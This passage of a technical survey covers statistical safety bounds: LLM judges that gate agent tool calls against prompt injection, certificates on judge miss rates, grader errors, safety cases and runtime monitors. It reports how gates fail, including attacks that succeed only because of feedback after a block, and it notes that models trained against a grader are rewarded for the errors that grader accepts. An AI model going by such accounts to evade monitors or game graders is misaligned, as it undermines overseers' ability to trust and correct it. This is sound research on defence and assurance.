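The information given to the judge also matters. In another test, Ray gave judges 123 pairs of identical actions. The instruction came from the user in one case of each pair and from an untrusted document in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action the higher risk score in nearly all pairs, while one with 3 billion usually scored the two alike. A judge given only the action cannot distinguish the two cases, and no calibration method can supply the missing information.

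### What happened when the gate was running

Ray also added gates to a working agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and ran 949 episodes in each condition. Ray fixed the thresholds by hand, so these runs test how gates affect an agent, not whether a conformal guarantee holds.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
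| 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced attacks, but the lighter gate's improvement was within the range of chance once Ray accounted for differences between types of task.

All the successful attacks happened in the 389 episodes about banking, travel and office messaging, and none in the 560 involving email, calendars and files. With the stricter gate, attacks succeeded in about 1% of episodes in the vulnerable settings, more than twice the overall rate. In the email and calendar episodes, the gate blocked 85% of calls and cut completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attacks had succeeded there.

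Ray then reran the 389 vulnerable episodes and compared outcomes pair by pair. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes these new successes to feedback, since the route an agent takes after a block can lead it into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

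Some of the new attacks may be due to chance rather than the gate. The agent's behavior varied between runs, and even without a gate, the number of successful attacks in these settings fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second. Comparing two ungated runs pair by pair would show how many outcomes change by chance. The 22 new attacks under the lighter gate are therefore an upper estimate of the harm it caused in that test.

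### Three certificates from 2026

Three papers from the second half of 2026 offer certificates. Those by Lamb and colleagues and by Jawad and colleagues concern judges, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) concerns unsafe output from the model that writes the answers. The papers certify different events, so their numbers can't be ranked against one another.

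| Certificate | Certified event | Main assumptions | Sample | Number obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge's overall error rate is below a limit, with 95% confidence | Independent cases; monitored model, its settings and its prompts stay the same | 792 to 300,567 labelled cases | 36–40% with the smallest dataset, 17–23% with the largest |
| Jawad and colleagues | Judge misses at most a chosen share of attacks, with 90% confidence | Independent attacks from the same distribution as in use | At least 51 attacks for a 10% target with 20 candidates | Targets of 10%, 20% and 30% |
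| Nazeri and colleagues | Model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt with at least a stated probability | Access to the model's token probabilities; a harmful opening stays harmful | About 1,000 generated tokens | 0 to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Lamb and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory, so they can train a judge and certify it on the same data. Their bound depends on how short a description they can give of what training changed. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, they compressed the change to 80 bits. Only a limited number of judges can be described in 80 bits, and the bound in effect covers them all, much as Learn then Test covers every setting on its list. On the largest dataset, describing the changes from ordinary fine-tuning took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and the bound was then 100%, which any judge meets.

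Certifying without held-out data gives loose error bounds when data are scarce. On the smallest dataset, one judge made errors on 16.8% of test cases, but its certified upper bound was 36.7%. If engineers had frozen that judge and found the same error rate on 396 fresh cases, half the size of the dataset, the exact binomial upper limit would have been about 20%. They would have had less training data, but the gap between the bounds is wide enough that a held-out test looks like the better choice for a safety argument.

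Overall error is also a poor measure for a guard. Even under the best certified error bound, 16.9%, a judge could miss every unsafe answer if fewer than 16.9% of answers are unsafe.

The certificate from Jawad and colleagues avoids this problem because it bounds the miss rate among attacks. They adjust the judge's written instructions instead of a threshold, since many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to set one. In their simpler method, a language model writes 20 candidate instructions, and each has to pass the exact binomial test at level δ/20. With a 10% target miss rate, a candidate needs at least 51 attacks to pass, even if it misses none. The method could not certify any candidate in 4 of 12 settings.

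Their other method rewrites the instructions in response to test results, and it succeeded in all 12. Reusing calibration data this way normally invalidates a bound, so the method restricts the information that the search receives from the calibration attacks. For each new candidate, it computes one limit from the training attacks and another from the calibration attacks. If the training limit is higher, the search receives only that limit. Otherwise it receives a rounded result, which uses up part of δ. Because the number of possible replies is finite, the method can divide δ among all the paths the search might take.

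On fresh attacks, no certified judge exceeded its target. At the 10% target, the adaptive method with an older judge model let through 58% of harmless inputs on one dataset and 83% on another. With a newer judge model, it let through 78% and 94%.

Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this sum, even if the search misses most harmful answers, and the bound doesn't need a confidence level.

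A safety argument needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the same experiments gave only weak ones. Within the same budget of about 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced between 11 and 95 complete answers per setting, none of them harmful. The upper bounds were therefore between 3.8% and 28%, at 95% confidence. In one typical setting, the lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound was 5.2%. The lower bound can refute a developer's claim that a prompt produces harm less than once in ten million answers, but it can't support a claim that harm is rare.

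Of the three, only the attack certificate gives a number that engineers could put directly into an error budget for a gate. Its targets of 10% to 30% would suit a system where other safeguards stop most of the attacks the judge misses. The engineers would have to show how often those safeguards fail on the same attacks.

### When a model grades the answers

Every bound on text depends on labels that mark which outputs were wrong. People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers often have another program or language model grade them. The bound then applies to the grader's labels. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. This rule would mislabel refusals that mention a listed word and dangerous answers that contain none. Their proof also requires that an answer whose opening is labeled harmful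 keep that label whatever follows. A word list meets this condition, but a language model may label the opening harmful and the full answer safe.

Agreement among graders is weak evidence that they are right. Ray found that models from seven companies agreed with one another more than with the benchmark's labels, which recorded whether an instruction came from a user or an attacker. The models may have lacked the information they needed, or they may share blind spots.

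A small sample graded by people can correct for the grader's errors. The simplest correction adds two limits:

P(answer is wrong) ≤ P(grader rejects it) + P(grader accepts it although it is wrong).

Suppose a grader accepts all of 29,956 answers, which limits the first term to 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. People then check 299 of these answers, chosen at random, and find no errors. That limits the second term only to 1%, so the total is 1.01%, and the chances of the two samples being unlucky also add up. To bring the second term down to 10⁻³, people would have to check 2,995 answers. With those labels, they could have certified the model to that level without a grader.

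Graders are more useful for estimating common errors. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and co-authors described a method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Engineers take the grader's average over a large sample and add the average difference between human and grader scores on a small one. For example, suppose a grader rejects 8% of 50,000 answers. People grade 500 answers and find 15 errors that the grader missed and 5 answers that it wrongly rejected. The correction is (15 − 5)/500, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 10%. Its standard error is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the 500 human grades alone, and matching it without the grader would take about 1,100 human grades.

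The normal approximation behind these standard errors is again unsafe when errors are rare. If people and the grader agree on all 500 answers, the estimated correction is zero, but the grader may still be missing errors in up to 0.6% of cases. Engineers can instead apply the betting bound to the differences, but meeting a strict target will then require many more human grades.

Epidemiologists use another correction for imperfect medical tests. If a grader rejects a share f of answers, wrongly rejects a share a of the good ones and misses a share m of the bad ones, the true error rate is

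(f − a)/(1 − a − m).

In the example, f is 8%, a is 5/450 and m is 15/50, which again gives 10%. Engineers can reuse a and m when the proportion of bad answers changes. But m was estimated from only 50 bad answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The corrected error rate could therefore be anywhere from 8.5% to 12.7%, even if f and a were known exactly.

All these corrections require the human-graded answers to be a random sample of answers from the system that engineers want to certify. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, and the grader may be worse at spotting them. The risk is greatest if developers trained the new version to score well with the same grader, because training then rewards the errors that the grader accepts. The engineers would need a fresh human-graded sample for each new version.

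## Putting the bound into a safety case and keeping it valid

An error bound applies to one version of a component in one setting, and someone has to record that version and setting. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test log. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence, or smaller claims, to the claim.

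The delivery robot's top claim is that at most one trip in 1,000 is unsafe because of the listed causes. The three error budgets supply the smaller claims, and the union bound and the proof about the brake controller connect them to the top claim.

### A claim for the detector

"The detector is 99.94% reliable" is too vague to check. A reviewer could check this version:

> Detector 3.2, with its confidence threshold at 0.30, fails to report a stationary obstacle in the path within 4 metres on at most 6 in 10,000 trips (α = 6 × 10⁻⁴), where a trip is one complete run between the two buildings. The test would wrongly support this limit for at most 5% of possible samples (δ = 0.05). The claim covers trips on the current path at up to 3 metres per second, under brake controller 2.1, with visibility of at least 60 metres and no snow. It rests on 4,992 trips without a miss, chosen at random from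 all such trips between March and May, and it expires at the end of August.

The sampling unit matters because a reader who thought the limit was per frame would accept misses on up to 12% of trips. The dates also matter because random selection makes the sample exchangeable with that spring's other trips, but not with trips from June to August. Applying the claim to the summer is therefore an assumption, and the expiry date limits how long the operator relies on that assumption.

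The claim holds only if four supporting claims are also true.

| Supporting claim | What the reviewer should ask to see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test trips are a random sample of the trips covered | A list of all eligible trips, the random selection, and the reason for every dropped trip | Engineers drop ten trips with unreadable video. If the detector missed an obstacle on all ten, the sample's miss rate was 0.2% |
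| The labels are correct | Labels for a random subset from a second team that has not seen the detector's output | Labellers notice only half the misses. The test then supports a limit of only 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Nobody used the test trips for training, tuning or choosing a detector | Access logs and the date on which the engineers froze the detector | The 5% limit on wrong results no longer holds |
| The deployed components are the tested ones | Digital fingerprints of the network, camera software and controller | The evidence describes another system |

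The last claim is hard to support when a supplier runs the model on its own computers. Lee and colleagues point out that such a model can change outside the system owner's control. The owner needs a contract that keeps the version fixed, or the claim may become false without anyone noticing.

### Doubt about the assumptions

Let A be the event that all the supporting claims are true. The probability of failure is at most α if A holds and at most 1 if it doesn't, so

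P(failure) ≤ α + P(A is false).

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives a slightly sharper version. If an expert has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the overall probability the expert assigns to failure is at most x + y − xy.

With α = 10⁻⁴ and 1% doubt, this gives 0.0101. Tightening α to 10⁻⁵ would take 299,572 failure-free trips instead of 29,956 and would lower the total only to 0.01001. Halving the doubt instead would lower the total to 0.0051. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who wants to use a failure probability of 10⁻³ must be 99.91% confident that the true figure is below 10⁻⁴.

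An unlucky sample usually leaves the miss rate only a little above the limit, whereas a false assumption can raise it by any amount. If the assumptions hold and the engineers set the detector's threshold by the worst of 4,992 trips, its miss rate averaged over lucky and unlucky samples is at most 1 in 4,993.

Operating experience can reduce the total quickly. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. The worst-case failure probability falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands. By the same calculation, one day of 1,000 failure-free trips would lower the robot's worst-case probability from 0.0101 to about 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, because a detector that failed on many trips would almost certainly have failed at least once that day.

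But this works only if someone notices every failure and later trips resemble that day's, and these are among the assumptions in doubt. Trips on a clear day in July don't show how often failures occur in fog. The calculation also assumes that trips are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this assumption gives cautious results at first but increasingly optimistic ones after many tests.

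Engineers can also limit the harm that follows when an assumption is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, write the total risk as

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not ok,

where P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not ok is the risk if it isn't. If one trip in ten has an obstacle, even a blind robot hits something on at most 10% of trips. With 1% doubt and α = 10⁻⁴, R is then 1.1 × 10⁻³ instead of 0.0101. A backup sensor that prevents 90% of the remaining collisions would lower it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, provided that the false assumption doesn't disable the backup too.

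The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain is a real example. Its software protection system was originally allowed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop and colleagues recount that a review of the whole plant then showed 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also protect the reactor. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it with high confidence.

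### Can anyone put a number on the doubt?

The detector's budget is 6 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineers prove α = 10⁻⁴ and a false assumption could mean certain failure, their total doubt about the assumptions can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting that equally among the four supporting claims requires almost 99.99% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine evidence about labelling or sampling that would justify that much confidence.

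Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, met the same problem with much looser targets. They examined part of an argument that an AI model cannot help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, but found that trying to estimate it could improve the safety case.

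Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended adding up doubts in this way, but now recommend it only in special cases. The total grows with the number of claims and largely ignores how they are related. Two different tests of the same property should raise confidence, but adding their doubts lowers it. Their new method therefore distinguishes claims that address the same concerns from claims that address separate ones. This distinction helps little with the detector's four supporting claims, because the bound can fail if any one of them is false.

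The best-known critics are Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when practitioners used it, and noted that proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. In one method they examined, confidence that a list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.01% while confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

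Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would multiply by the confidence in the list, so the result would fall to 0.009%. They say they would also have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating anything. This answers the counterexample but not the complaint about missing evidence, because the formula's inputs may still be guesses. Applying such methods also takes effort, and *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) develops a way to estimate how many decisions they require from users.

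It seems better to keep the measured α separate from the judged doubt. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides a notation in which a claim can carry its assumption up to the top of the argument. The top claim would then read "at most one unsafe trip in 1,000, if summer trips resemble spring ones". The engineers can add that the detector's budget fails if the total doubt exceeds 0.05%, and a reviewer can judge whether doubt that large is credible without trusting anyone's estimate of it.

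### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions can be checked while the system runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, do this in three steps:

1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, combined by "and", "or" and "not".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and adjust the estimates on recorded data.
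3. Combine the estimates. If safety needs both of two assumptions, for instance, multiply them.

The combined confidence tracks the real chance of safety only if the model in the proof accounts for most safe behaviour and breaking the assumptions usually leads to failure. Otherwise the monitor raises alarms about runs that end safely. Limiting only overconfidence has weaker requirements. The proof must be correct, and the combined confidence must not overstate the chance that the assumptions hold. The results for combining monitors cover only two assumptions, which must be independent given the combined confidence.

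The framework was tested in two simulations. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley, and the proof covered only the gentler of two possible slopes. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam. The table shows the product of the two monitors.

| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,002 | 194 |
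| Rated a safe case above an unsafe one (50% is chance) | 78% | 82% |
| Same measure for the better single monitor | 70% | 80% |
| Average gap between stated confidence and actual safety | 13 points | 11 points |
| Largest overstatement in any confidence band | 18 points | 18 points |

Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. One of the car's monitors became more overconfident when it reported 90% or higher, the range a safety argument would rely on. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, the proven limit allows the product to overstate the chance that both assumptions hold by up to 25 percentage points.

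Errors of this size rule out using the combined confidence as evidence for a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁴. It can still serve as an alarm, and Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using it to switch to a backup controller or call for human help.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) attaches alarms to individual claims. In its example, a frame counts as a violation if a traffic cone detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises slowly while there are no violations and drops at once when one occurs, whereas an ordinary statistical update would hardly react to one failure after thousands of successes. Because of this, the resulting number no longer has its usual statistical meaning. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones, which are easy to get in the paper's simulator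 but not on a road.

### When the bound lapses

The safety case should state in advance which events end the claim and what the robot does then.

| Event | Response | What restores the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, threshold, camera, brake controller or path | Fallback from the first trip | A new test sample |
| Snow, or visibility under 60 metres | Fallback until conditions improve | Better conditions, since the claim never covered such trips |
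| Alarm from a statistical test for shift | Fallback for the whole fleet | An explanation and a new test sample |
| A miss that shows an assumption was false, such as an object that labellers had overlooked | Fallback for the whole fleet | Corrected labels and a new test sample |
| 26 or more misses in 30,000 trips | Fallback for the whole fleet | A repaired detector and a new test sample |
| Expiry date | Fallback | A new test sample |

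One ordinary miss doesn't refute the claim, because a limit of 6 in 10,000 allows about 18 misses in a month. If the true rate is at the limit, the chance of 26 or more misses in a month is under 5%.

The visibility limit is the boundary of the densest fog category used by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, and an instrument can measure visibility without the detector. The engineers should draw the test trips only from those on which no trigger fired, since these are the trips where the robot will rely on the bound.

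Renewing the bound every quarter is practical. Four quarterly tests at 95% confidence each could leave up to a 20% chance that at least one gives a wrong result, so for 95% confidence over the whole year, the engineers need 7,302 labelled trips without a miss each quarter, or about 80 a day.

The fallback must not depend on the lapsed bound. For instance, the robot could slow to 0.5 metres per second and brake when a soft bumper touches something. If the brakes act at once, it stops within 8.3 centimetres, so a bumper 10 centimetres deep would absorb the contact. The lower speed would lengthen a trip from 20 seconds to two minutes.

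### Proof, statistics and judgement

Researchers disagree about how much a safety case should rest on statistical bounds. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of advanced AI should aim for much stronger evidence. Their programme has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification. Their best argument is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests cover only a sample and may miss the situations with the worst outcomes.

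Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The braking proof by Akinwande and colleagues, for example, holds for a real car only as far as their image model is accurate. Doubt about the model adds to the total, just as doubt about exchangeability does. A model that allows for more than can really happen reduces this doubt, but it may make safety impossible to prove.

Control engineers such as Lindemann and his co-authors present conformal bounds as guarantees that are usable now. The bounds require no model of the camera or the network, and engineers can partly satisfy the main assumption by sampling at random. Supporters of proof can answer that random sampling covers only the past, and that an attacker or a new site can suddenly invalidate the bound. The engineers have the stronger argument when a system has a safe fallback and a steady supply of labelled cases, but not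 when its first failure could be catastrophic.

A third position is to cover part of the safety case with proofs about the software around the AI model. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) assumes nothing about the model itself, which may request any action the software can express. It uses a tool called Dafny to prove that PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, reads files only inside a permitted folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps, whatever the model requests. The proof needs no calibration data and remains valid if the model becomes more capable or tries to cause harm.

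This guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. It also depends on how restrictive the list of permitted actions is. If the list includes running arbitrary commands, the proof rules out very little. An agent can also do harm with permitted actions, for instance by putting false figures in a report. Moon and Varshney accept that their method does not cover properties such as truthfulness, and they call for a formal way to combine the method with statistical bounds.

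People who distrust all numerical guarantees can point to the space shuttle Challenger. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. Verbal estimates can also mislead, as when officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. One advantage of a claim like the detector's is that later trips can prove it wrong. The objection to numbers is stronger when they are used to express doubt about the assumptions, because there is usually nothing to count.
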